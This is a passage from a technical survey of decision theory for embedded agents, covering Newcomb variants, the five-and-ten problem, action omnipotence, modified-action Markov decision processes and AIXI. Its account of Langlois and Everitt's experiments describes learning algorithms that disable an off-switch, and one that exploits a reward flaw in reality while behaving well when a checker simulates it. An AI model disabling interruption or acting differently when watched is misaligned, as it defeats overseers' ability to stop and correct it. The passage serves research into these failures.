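| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Sign, then take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, then take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Do neither, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Do neither, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

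The evidential agents refuse to look, even though looking is free, because once they have seen what is in the box, their choice is no longer evidence about its contents, and they will take both boxes. "Look, then take one box" has a high policy-evidential value, but it isn't time-consistent. The causal agent is willing to look, since it will take both boxes anyway. But it signs the contract, paying $300,000 to bind itself to a choice that the evidential agents make without one. Refusing free information and paying for the contract are about equally embarrassing.

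A third example separates the two evidential theories. An agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. It can see a doctor, which removes the parasite but reduces its payoff by 4. If it doesn't see the doctor, it will certainly meet a kitten when healthy, but only with probability 0.2 when infected. As before, infected agents are more likely to pet the kitten, and an agent following either evidential theory would leave it alone.

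The action-evidential agent assigns a probability of 2/5 to falling ill without meeting a kitten, and values skipping the doctor at about −4.29. This is worse than the −4 it assigns to seeing the doctor, so it goes. The policy-evidential agent also uses as evidence the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten. This lowers the probability from 2/5 to 10/31 and raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.55, so it stays at home. The causal agent sees the doctor, because skipping the visit and petting any kitten it meets is worth −4.4.

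The policy-evidential result depends on the probabilities assigned to a choice that has no effects, which should be irrelevant. In the model, an agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still makes this second choice, and each option has probability 1/2. If one option instead had probability 0.01, a policy that includes it would make falling ill seem very unlikely, and the value of skipping the doctor would rise to about −0.57. Everitt and colleagues consider whether an agent could use improbable actions to make bad news less likely. They answer that most such policies aren't time-consistent, because the improbable action usually isn't the best one when the time comes. But when a choice has no effects, all options are equally good, so time consistency doesn't rule out a policy that includes the improbable one.

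### Single moments of choice

These theories assume that an agent remains the same agent throughout its lifetime. An alternative proposal about embedded agents treats single moments of choice as basic. Each moment takes one action and then becomes part of the world's history. Whatever acts next is a new moment that the action helped create, and it may or may not resemble the previous one. On this view, updating a memory is a special case of self-modification, and self-modification is a special case of building a successor.

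At three o'clock, the server program normally adds an entry to its record, which changes what the four o'clock program will know. If it deletes its settings instead, it changes the rule that the four o'clock program will follow. The standard model treats adding an entry as a routine update and can't represent deleting the settings, while the proposal describes both as the program at one moment affecting the program at the next. The proposal also makes the Newcomb variants simple to describe. The agent that refuses to look keeps information from its successor, and the agent that signs the contract changes its successor's incentives.

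An agent that acts only once isn't necessarily short-sighted, because it can care about the distant future. The proposal is only a way of looking at the problem, and it doesn't supply a value function or define what counts as an act or how long a moment lasts. For a program whose files nearly always survive from one hour to the next, modeling the agent as lasting is simpler and almost always accurate.

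### Actions the agent knows it won't take

Conditioning on an action requires dividing by its probability, so P(*e* | *a*) is undefined if the agent is certain it won't do *a*. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability after every possible history, in every hidden state. The predictor in their version of Newcomb's problem must therefore sometimes be wrong. They acknowledge that this requirement doesn't match their agents, which follow fixed policies that never take most of these actions. A similar requirement applies to Joint AIXI, an idealized learner that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

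Intervention is less vulnerable because its formula needs only P(*e* | *s*, *a*). A designer can specify this probability even for an action the program never takes, because she sees the program from outside. An agent that reasons about its own code may find this harder, even with the simplest choice.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

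Given enough time to search, the agent always finds such a proof, even though it seems that it never should. The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Under this theorem, if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. This is surprising, according to the journal Inference, because if the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so every sentence of this form is true, yet the system can prove only those where it can already prove *P*.

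Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. The agent then finds the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
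5. Steps 1 to 4 therefore show that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning.
6. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. The sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logical sense of "if" because the agent doesn't take the $10. The mistake is in the design, which uses this kind of sentence to estimate what would happen if the agent acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant call such estimates spurious counterfactuals and note that more thinking doesn't correct them.

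Some readers doubt the step from "provable" to "true". One reply in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* correctly points out that an agent could prove it will take the $5 and respond by taking the $10. Step 2 holds only because this particular agent acts on what it proves.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines an agent that looks for a separate proof about each action and takes the action with the best proven result. This agent can fail in the same way, but only if it knows that its search would find "if I take the 10, I get 0" before any other sentence about the 10.

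A version of Löb's theorem also holds for systems with limited time and memory, as Critch (2016) proves in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. He uses it to show that programs that can write proofs about each other can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player does better by betraying the other. Forbidding agents to reason about their own actions could therefore also prevent this kind of cooperation.

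### Repairs and their costs

One simple repair is to search for short proofs first. This works in the basic problem because it is easy to prove that taking the $10 brings 10. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs can also be short and don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated universe the agent may find the spurious proof first. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also argues against Garrabrant's earlier suggestion that proof length could identify the right counterfactual.

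Vladimir Nesov proposed another repair, known as playing chicken with the universe. Before evaluating its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately, which would make the proven statement false. A sound system can't prove false statements, so the agent never finds such a proof. It therefore can't reach absurd conclusions about an action by first proving that it won't take it.

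Benson-Tilsen proves that, for his class of agents, something equivalent to this rule is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result. For every action, the agent must first try to prove that the action leads to the best possible outcome. Spurious proofs then make an action look too good instead of too bad. If the agent could prove that it won't take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 leads to the best possible outcome, so it would take the $10.

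The drawback is that the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen calls this unappealing and says it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities, where its counterpart may give the neglected action only an infinitesimal probability.

His agent can also look up whether any given sentence is provable, which no real program can do. The post *a solution to spurious counterfactuals for functional* describes an agent without this ability. This agent searches through proofs in order of length and stops considering an action once it has proved what the action would lead to. If arithmetic is consistent and the shortest such proof has length *n*, no proof of length *n* or less can show that the agent won't take the action. The search can continue to *n* + 100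 for a larger safety margin, but this takes more time. The guarantee covers only spurious results that depend on first proving that the agent won't take the action.

Proof-based agents can make strange choices even with a chicken rule. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing brings −10 and crosses anyway. It must also have proved a different result for crossing, so arithmetic is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that it does. The agent therefore stays where it is, although the bridge is safe if arithmetic is consistent.

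In practice, no real agent is completely certain of its actions, because hardware can fail. This uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose the server program waits only when a memory fault garbles its output, once in 1,000 hours, and the same fault destroys data, a loss of 100. Freeing space is worth 1, and deliberately waiting would be worth 2. Conditioning gives waiting a value of 2 − 100 = −98, so the program chooses to free space every hour and never finds out that deliberately waiting is better. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which an agent always turns left because it would only turn right if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

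The agent can instead take each action now and then on purpose, at moments it can't predict. If it explored this way 1% of the time, the server program would try its less favoured option about 88 times a year and would soon find out what waiting does. But it would also try plainly harmful options, such as deleting customers' data, if they were on its list.

Exploration also tests only what happens when an action is a surprise. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read her source code. If she steals only as a rare experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think it worth punishing. She would therefore learn from her experiments that stealing is worthwhile, even though she won't get the job if stealing is her normal policy.

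### Choosing the output of a decision procedure

A designer outside the five-and-ten problem can solve it easily by substituting an agent that takes the $5, then one that takes the $10, and comparing what they get. Demski and Garrabrant argue that to do this she must already have separated the agent from the rest of the universe, which is most of the problem. An agent inside the universe can't observe that separation. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that decision theory needs an account of "counterpossibles", which are counterfactuals about something logically impossible, such as a program returning an output that it provably doesn't return. They examine one approach that uses graphical models and another that uses proof search.

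Functional decision theory is an attempt to build on this idea. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, object that evidential theory uses conditional probabilities as counterfactuals and that causal theory relies on impossible interventions. In their theory, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting the results everywhere that procedure runs. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present new counterexamples to both older theories and argue that functional decision theory handles them. In one counterexample, the best action is causally dominated, meaning that some other action has better effects in every possible state.

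Functional decision theory would change what "free space" means for two copies of the server program that share the work of deleting logs. Intervening on one copy's phrase gives 4 GB, but under the theory, a copy considering "free space" should count the full 8 GB, because the same procedure determines both copies' phrases. Everitt and colleagues note that their causal graphs omit this kind of connection between identical programs because it is logical rather than causal.

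The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a journal and later published his report, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He recommended revising and resubmitting the paper, but he thinks the theory is wrong. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares concede that every full version of the theory they know of needs counterfactuals about logical impossibilities and a notion of similarity. The five-and-ten problem shows how hard it is to supply those counterfactuals. The server would need a notion of similarity as soon as an administrator updated one copy of the program but not the other. If the two versions still agreed in 95% of hours, the theory as it stands wouldn't determine whether "free space" should count for 4 GB, 8 GB or something in between.

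## Separating the action chosen from the action carried out

The estimate assumes that the script will run, whether "free space" counts for 4 GB or 8 GB. On a real machine, the script can time out or the command can fail on a worn disk, and the hour then passes as if the program had waited. A specification therefore needs separate terms for the chosen action, which the policy outputs, and the executed action, which takes place in the environment. Philosophers have similarly debated whether a person's options are the things she can do or only the things she can decide to do.

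### Action omnipotence

*Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (Pollock, 2002) uses the term "action omnipotence" for the assumption that people can always perform the actions they are choosing between. Its example is a choice between going to a movie and reading a book at home. The only way to the movie is by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The standard formula for an action's expected value averages over what would happen if the person performed it. This leaves out the strike, because the strike makes her less likely to get to the cinema but doesn't make being there less enjoyable.

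One fix is to evaluate attempts. Suppose someone offers you $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling your right one, which is paralysed and may not recover in time. Trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 times the probability of success, so it is the better choice if that probability is above 0.1.

But people can't always try. If you watch someone burn a wooden block and she then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. Pollock also considers evaluating decisions, and objects that a decision can have effects of its own. Deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry, even if actually running would not. His solution is a formula that counts both ways of failing:

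expected utility(*A*) = P(can try *A*) × [EV(try *A*) − EV(nothing | can try *A*)]

EV stands for expected value, and "nothing" means performing none of the alternatives. Suppose you get $10 whatever you do. Action *A* adds another $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Action *B* adds $1 and always works. Multiplying the totals by the chance of being able to try gives $10 for *A* and $11 for *B*, which wrongly ranks *B* above *A*. The formula counts only what each action adds, so *A* gets 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and *B* gets 1 × (11 − 10) = 1.

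Pollock proves that ranking actions by this formula is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try to do *A* if you can try to do *A*". On the server, the program can't try to free space during an hour when the script isn't listening. If the script starts and then times out, the program has tried and failed. The timed-out script may slow the disk for an hour, and that harm counts against the attempt.

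### Options as decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, defends the view that Pollock rejects. In a chapter called "Options and the Subjective Ought", he asks what should be on a person's list of options when what she ought to do depends on her beliefs. His main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She could in fact ford it, and that would be the best outcome, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be odd to call her irrational for turning back, and he proposes three conditions for an option:

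1. The agent is able to do it.
2. The agent believes that she is able to do it.
3. Any agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same option.

Fording the creek fails the second condition. Even if Jane were confident that she could ford the creek, doing so would fail the third, because a twin with the same beliefs and desires might be at a creek that the twin can't cross. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make at that moment, such as deciding to ford the creek.

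This view also gives a single answer where other lists of options conflict. Suppose a professor is invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and not write it, which is what he expects would happen if he accepted. He ought to accept if his options are "accept and write", "accept and not write" and "decline", but he ought to decline if they are just "accept" and "decline". For Hedden, the professor's only options now are decisions. Since he believes that any decision to accept would end without an article, he ought to decide to decline.

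The post *What are our options? (again)* agrees that the creek example refutes the definition of an option as anything the agent is able to do, but objects that Hedden wrongly attributes this definition to Jeffrey and David Lewis. Hedden himself quotes Jeffrey describing an option, as a first approximation, as a sentence the agent can be *sure* is true if he wishes it to be. This supports the objection, because Jane isn't sure she can cross the creek.

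### Options that depend on the world

In *Options Must Be External* (Koon, 2020), the main target is the combination of Hedden's first and third conditions. The argument has three steps:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be another agent in exactly the same mental state who is about to die, perhaps because of a bus she hasn't seen.
2. Making a decision takes time. The second agent can't finish one, so by the first condition she has no options.
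3. By the third condition, the first agent has the same options as the second, which means none.

People clearly have options sometimes, so one of the conditions must be wrong. Koon keeps the first, because a theory without it could require someone to do something impossible, such as change the past. An agent's options therefore depend partly on the world outside her, even when she is only making a decision.

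Hedden considered a demon that would strike someone down for being about to make a certain decision, and replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to such a person. Koon answers with a guardian angel whose only intervention would be to stop a man from deciding to jump into a woodchipper. The man never considers jumping, but he spends his savings on lottery tickets instead of investing them. The angel's presence doesn't seem to exempt him from the demands of rationality.

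The dying twin case is easy to build on a server by running two copies of a program with identical memory and having the operating system kill one a millisecond before it can emit its phrase. A complete record of a program's memory therefore doesn't determine which phrases it can emit.

Koon proposes that an option is a combination of the smallest movements the agent consciously controls, one for each muscle or mental faculty, and accepts that this makes the list of options enormous. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, still describes philosophical work on the subject as scarce.

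Jane needs a single list to choose from, but the designer of a server program can write down both the phrase and the deletion, along with the probability that the phrase leads to the deletion. Koon's argument gives the designer a reason to include that probability even when the output is as simple as a phrase.

### A decision process with two actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide a formal model with a place for this probability. They start from a Markov decision process, the version of the standard model in which the current state contains all that matters for the future. It has a table of probabilities for the next state, P_S(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), a reward R(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. They add one function:

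P_A(*a* | π, *s*) = the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the policy is π

The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the probabilities of the executed actions the empirical policy, written π̇. Rewards and next states depend only on the executed action. If the server's script times out in 20% of hours and the virtual policy frees space with probability 0.5, the empirical policy frees space with probability 0.4 and waits with probability 0.6.

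P_A takes the whole policy as its input because some modifications depend on more than a single choice. Suppose an engineer compresses a policy by rounding its probabilities to the nearest tenth. A policy that frees space with probability 0.96 and waits with probability 0.04 becomes one that never waits, while one that does each with probability 0.5 stays the same. The compressed policy runs in place of the original, and no separate fault intercepts a "wait", so the engineer has to compare the two policies to find the difference.

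The same function can describe damaged motors, random exploration, harm that an agent does to itself, and interruption by a supervisor. In the last case, a developer may want the agent to learn as if nobody had interrupted it. Kenton and colleagues redraw the model with the executed action as a separate chance variable between the decision and the next state, which shows that the agent decides before it can observe any modification.

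### Four objectives

In an ordinary decision process, several ways of defining a good policy agree. Many learning algorithms use an action value, Q(*s*, *a*), which is the expected total reward if *a* takes place in *s* and the agent then carries on. It consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. When something modifies the actions, the result depends on which action the algorithm assumes in that next state:

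- **Reward maximization** doesn't need action values. It compares whole policies by the total reward they bring in practice.
- **Bellman optimality** assumes that the best action takes place next: Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max Q(*s*′, *a*′)].
- **Virtual policy value** draws the next action *a*′ from π, the policy as written.
- **Empirical policy value** draws *a*′ from π̇, the actions as executed.

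Under the last three objectives, the agent then picks the action with the highest value in each state. Langlois and Everitt prove one proposition about each objective:

1. A policy satisfies reward maximization if and only if it is optimal for the process with its modifications.
2. A policy and its action values satisfy Bellman optimality if and only if they are optimal for the process *without* modifications. The proof is short, because P_A appears nowhere in the equations.
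3. The same is true of virtual policy value. Its equations are the ordinary ones for the value of π, and a policy that always picks the best action by its own values is optimal in an ordinary process.
4. For any fixed policy, the empirical policy values are equal to the values of π̇ in the process without modifications. They are therefore correct about what follows once an action has taken place.

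The fourth proposition is only about evaluating a policy. When an agent uses these values to pick an action, it compares what each action is worth if it happens, and ignores the chance that the action it picks won't be carried out.

### A fault that strikes half the time

A constructed example shows how much these objectives can differ. The agent first chooses left or right. Left is worth 6 and ends the task. Right leads to a second choice between a risky action worth 10 and a safe action worth 7. The safe action always works, but a fault replaces the risky action with one worth 0 half the time. There is no discounting.

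At the second choice, the action values are 10 for risky, 7 for safe and 0 for the dud. These values refer to executed actions, so whenever the fault occurs, the zero counts toward the dud's value and the risky action's value stays at 10.

| Objective | Value it gives to going right | First choice | Second choice, if reached | Average earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | 7 | Right | Safe | 7 |
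| Bellman optimality | 10 | Right | Risky | 5 |
| Virtual policy value | 10 | Right | Risky | 5 |
| Empirical policy value | 5 | Left | Risky | 6 |

Reward maximization means comparing the three sensible plans by the reward they bring: 6 for left, 5 for right then risky, and 7 for right then safe. Under Bellman optimality and virtual policy value, the agent expects 10 and gets 5. Under empirical policy value, the agent correctly predicts that it will average 5 if it goes right, since it would pick the risky action there. It avoids the fault by going left and never considers that it could go right and pick a different action.

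Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of avoiding a modification. An agent can steer towards states where the modification matters less, as the agent does here by going left, or it can adapt its choice in the state where the modification applies, as it would by picking the safe action. Reward maximization gives an incentive to do both. Empirical policy value gives an incentive only to steer, and the other two give neither incentive.

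The size of the loss depends on how often the fault occurs. Suppose that as a part wears out, the probability *f* that the fault replaces the risky action rises. Attempting the risky action then earns 10 × (1 − *f*) on average. Below *f* = 0.3, this is more than 7, and all four objectives lead to the same actions. Between 0.3 and 0.4, the agent under empirical policy value still goes right and picks the risky action, so it earns up to one point less than it could. Above 0.4, it goes left and earns a steady 6. Under Bellman optimality and virtual policy value, the agent keeps attempting the risky action no matter how worn the part is, and at *f* = 0.9 it earns 1.

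### What the algorithms learned

Each objective corresponds to a type of learning algorithm. Q-learning follows Bellman optimality. It updates a table of action values after every step, assuming the agent will take the best next action. Sarsa is similar but uses an actual next action, so it has two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws this action from the policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed. Evolution strategies maximize reward directly by varying whole policies and keeping those that score well.

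Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the action values of the process without modifications, as long as every action keeps taking place in every state. Virtual Sarsa's policy must also come to pick the highest-valued action. A policy that sometimes chooses at random doesn't guarantee that every action will keep taking place. If the fault in the constructed case replaced the risky action every time, the learner would never receive the 10, however often it chose that action.

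Empirical Sarsa converges if its objective has a solution, but sometimes there isn't one. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same choice, with γ = 0.9. The environment replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. A motor that overheats unless it rests occasionally would behave similarly. If the policy sometimes picks another action, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always pick it. But if the policy always picks action 3, the value of that action drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and action 1 is better, so no policy is best by its own values.

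Their experiments from 2021 tested the four algorithms in small simulated worlds:

- **Whisky-Gold.** The agent crosses a grid of eight squares to reach a goal. Drinking a bottle of whisky on the way brings a small reward, but afterwards a random move, usually away from the goal, replaces 90% of the agent's moves. Jan Leike and colleagues designed the original version in 2017.
- **Off-Switch.** An interruption may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless it first presses a button that disables the switch. This world also comes from Leike and colleagues.
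- **Simulation-Oversight.** The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task pays 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward pays one more in either. Before a real action takes place, a checker simulates the policy. If the policy exploits the flaw there, an abort worth −3 replaces the real action.
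- **Inverting bandit.** Three actions pay 1, 0 and −1, and the less probability the policy gives an action, the more likely that action is to take place.

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky | Disables the switch | Average reward, Simulation-Oversight | Average reward, inverting bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No | −2.6 | −0.46 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No | −2.6 | −0.46 |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes | 0.6 | −0.46 |
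| Evolution strategies | No | Yes | 2.7 | 0.55 |

The Simulation-Oversight averages follow from that world's rules and the algorithms' policies. Each algorithm settled on the same policy in all 100 runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and triggered the abort. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation. Evolution strategies found a policy that completes the task in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the two lowest-scoring algorithms arguably preferable here, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

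In the inverting bandit, three of the algorithms did worse than a policy that picks all three actions equally often, which would average 0. The experiment also included REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy's probabilities directly. It averaged −0.54 through a different mechanism from the others, and Langlois and Everitt left the study of its behaviour to future work.

Leike and colleagues had guessed that the relevant difference was between on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they are following, and off-policy ones, which learn about another. The results contradict this, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy. The experiments confirm the propositions in worlds small enough for a table of values, but they are weaker evidence about large neural networks, which don't store a separate value for each state and action.

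No algorithm did what a designer would want in both of the 2017 worlds, because each one either accounted for modifications or ignored them. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can change this by choosing what the algorithm observes. If Q-learning receives the action as it was before the whisky modified it, the modification falls outside the agent's boundary, as part of the environment's response, and the algorithm learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would not work in Simulation-Oversight, where what happens to a real action depends on what the policy would do in a different state.

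### Delayed and blended actions

Q-learning and Empirical Sarsa both require information about which action took place. Getting this information takes some engineering on a robot that keeps moving while its controller computes.

*Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) addresses this problem in DreamerV3, a learning system that keeps an internal summary of its situation. At each step, DreamerV3 updates the summary using the previous summary, its previous action and the latest observation. If the robot was still carrying out an older command, the system pairs the observation with the wrong action. The paper proposes a receipt that identifies the action that was applied, including the packet of commands it came from and its position in that packet. DreamerV3 uses this action in its update if the receipt arrives in time.

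A constructed example on the server shows what goes wrong without receipts. The script runs every command one hour late, each deletion removes 8 GB of logs, and the server writes 4 GB of new logs an hour. The program alternates between "free space" and "wait". When the program emits "free space", the script is carrying out the earlier "wait" and the disk loses 4 GB of free space, while in the hours when it emits "wait", the script deletes logs and the disk gains 4 GB. A log that pairs each phrase with the change in the same hour would therefore make waiting appear to free space. If a learner trusted this log and only waited, starting with 5 GB free and no deletion pending, the disk would be full within two hours.

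An executed action can also be a mixture of several choices. *SmoothRL* (2026) concerns robot policies that output chunks of several actions. Suppose the old chunk specifies a 4 cm movement, the new chunk specifies an 8 cm movement for the same moment, and the controller averages them to avoid a jerk. The robot moves 6 cm, which neither chunk specified. The critic, which scores actions, then has to evaluate the 6 cm movement, and any correction has to reach both chunks in proportion to their contributions.

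*SmoothRL* avoids this complication by having the robot execute the policy's output directly and putting the smoothness requirement into the optimization, so the chosen and executed actions are the same. This is simpler than recording the difference, but it is possible only when the difference comes from the designer's own software rather than from a hardware fault such as a worn motor.

### What the specification has to state

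The reward, the value function and the log can each refer to a different action. Suppose the agent in the constructed case reaches the second choice 100 times. It picks the risky action 80 times and the safe one 20 times, and the fault replaces 40 of the risky picks with the dud. The same 100 visits support opposite recommendations:

| The log records | Average for risky | Average for safe | Average for dud | Best entry |
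|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executed action | 10 (40 visits) | 7 (20 visits) | 0 (40 visits) | Risky |
| The chosen action | 5 (80 visits) | 7 (20 visits) | No visits | Safe |

Both sets of averages are correct. The first measures the value of each action once it has happened, and the second measures the value of choosing it on this machine. With the second log, even Q-learning would learn to go right and pick the safe action, and earn 7. A specification that refers only to "the value of the risky action" leaves open whether that value is 10 or 5.

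Recording the chosen action is more useful for an agent that has to pick something now, but its averages go out of date when the machine changes. If an engineer repairs the fault, the average of 5 for the chosen action becomes wrong immediately, while the average of 10 for the executed action remains correct. A log with both columns also contains the fault rate, 40 out of 80. A log of only the executed actions wouldn't show whether the agent had chosen the duds itself, and a log of only the chosen actions and their rewards wouldn't show whether the zeros came from a faulty part or from an environment in which the risky action sometimes gives no reward.

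The reward also needs a label saying whether it depends on the chosen action or the executed one. In Langlois and Everitt's model it depends on the executed action, so a failed attempt receives the dud's reward. If a designer instead gave the 10 for choosing the risky action, an agent that maximized reward would choose it every time and receive 10, even though half of its attempts accomplished nothing. On the server, such a design would reward the program for emitting "free space" even in hours when the script never ran.

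## Learning the effects of actions when the agent is part of the world

Langlois and Everitt's algorithms learned in worlds with a handful of states, which a designer had listed in advance. Nobody has written such a list for the server program, and one of its deletions may change the program itself while it learns. To find out whether such an agent can learn what its actions do, it helps to start with an ideal learner with unlimited memory and computing power. If even that learner fails, the cause must be how the model relates the agent to its world.

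### AIXI

The best-known ideal learner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the correct value. Each environment ν starts with the weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI predicts percepts with the weighted sum

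ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ)

The double bar means that the formula takes the actions as given and predicts only the percepts. After each percept, AIXI gives more weight to the environments that predicted it well. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose optimally later.

Some of the programs stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die.

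Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. This separation is built into the mathematics. Actions are inputs to every hypothesis, so no hypothesis explains where they come from, and only percepts change the hypotheses' weights. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

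LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* presents the objection that follows from this. AIXI's hypotheses assume that only sensory bits and action bits pass between the agent and its environment, but any real approximation of AIXI would be a physical object that its environment could damage in other ways. Many people concluded that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. Wyeth (2025), in a post with the same title as the paper, says he looked for a solid formal proof of this claim, couldn't find one, and investigated the question with Hutter.

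### One distribution for actions and percepts

Their most direct way to embed AIXI is to treat the whole history, actions included, as a single sequence that some program might have produced. Joint AIXI starts with a universal distribution ξ_U over such sequences, so each of its hypotheses predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. To evaluate an action, it conditions on the history *h* and the action *a*:

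ξ_U(*e* | *h*, *a*) = Σ *w*(ν | *h*, *a*) ν(*e* | *h*, *a*)

*w*(ν | *h*, *a*) = *w*(ν | *h*) × ν(*a* | *h*) / ξ_U(*a* | *h*)

In the second line, the agent's own action counts as evidence, so a hypothesis gains weight if it assigned that action a higher probability than the mixture did.

In the failing-disk example, emitting "free space" raises the weight Joint AIXI gives to the failing disk from 0.2 to 0.43, and waiting lowers it to 0.03. AIXI would keep the weight at 0.2 after either action, as long as no report about the disk arrived. Because Joint AIXI updates on its own actions, it follows a form of action-evidential decision theory.

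### Failing to learn that percepts copy actions

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on perhaps the simplest environment where actions matter. Every action is 0 or 1, and the percept repeats it. They show that joint AIXI can fail to learn this, though a person would notice it within a few rounds.

A constructed example shows how an action can mislead it. Take two hypotheses:

- **Copy** treats each action as a fair coin toss and predicts with certainty that the percept repeats it.
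- **Stop** predicts the first 11 actions and the first 10 percepts correctly and with certainty, and then produces nothing more.

Suppose Stop starts with 1/1,000 of Copy's weight. After ten rounds and the eleventh action, Copy has predicted every percept perfectly but gave the 11 actions a combined probability of only 1/2,048, while Stop gave them a probability of 1. Stop now has about twice Copy's weight, so the agent expects the correct percept with probability 0.33 and no percept with probability 0.67. An agent that updated only on percepts, as AIXI does, would give the correct percept a probability of 0.999.

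The eleventh percept then refutes Stop, but a universal distribution contains infinitely many hypotheses, including others that stop later. The problem can continue forever only if the actions follow no computable rule. Otherwise, some hypothesis predicts both the actions and the copying, and it eventually outweighs all the hypotheses that stop.

Wyeth and Hutter take the main step of their proof from a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. Translated to this setting, the theorem is that for some sequence of actions, the probability of the correct next percept falls below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely often. The probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of all the percepts so far, so it tends to zero. If the level were 0.9, a hundred percepts with probabilities below it would bring the product below 0.00003. Most of the predictions could still be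 nearly certain, and they need not get worse over time.

AIXI can't fail this way, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and always predicts correctly. If that environment starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the probability AIXI gives the whole percept string never falls below 1/1,000. AIXI can then give the correct percept a probability of 0.9 or less at most 65 times, however long it runs. Joint AIXI's predictions therefore don't "dominate" AIXI's, which would require them to always give a percept string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives it. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's predictions don't dominate joint AIXI's either, since treating actions as evidence should sometimes help.

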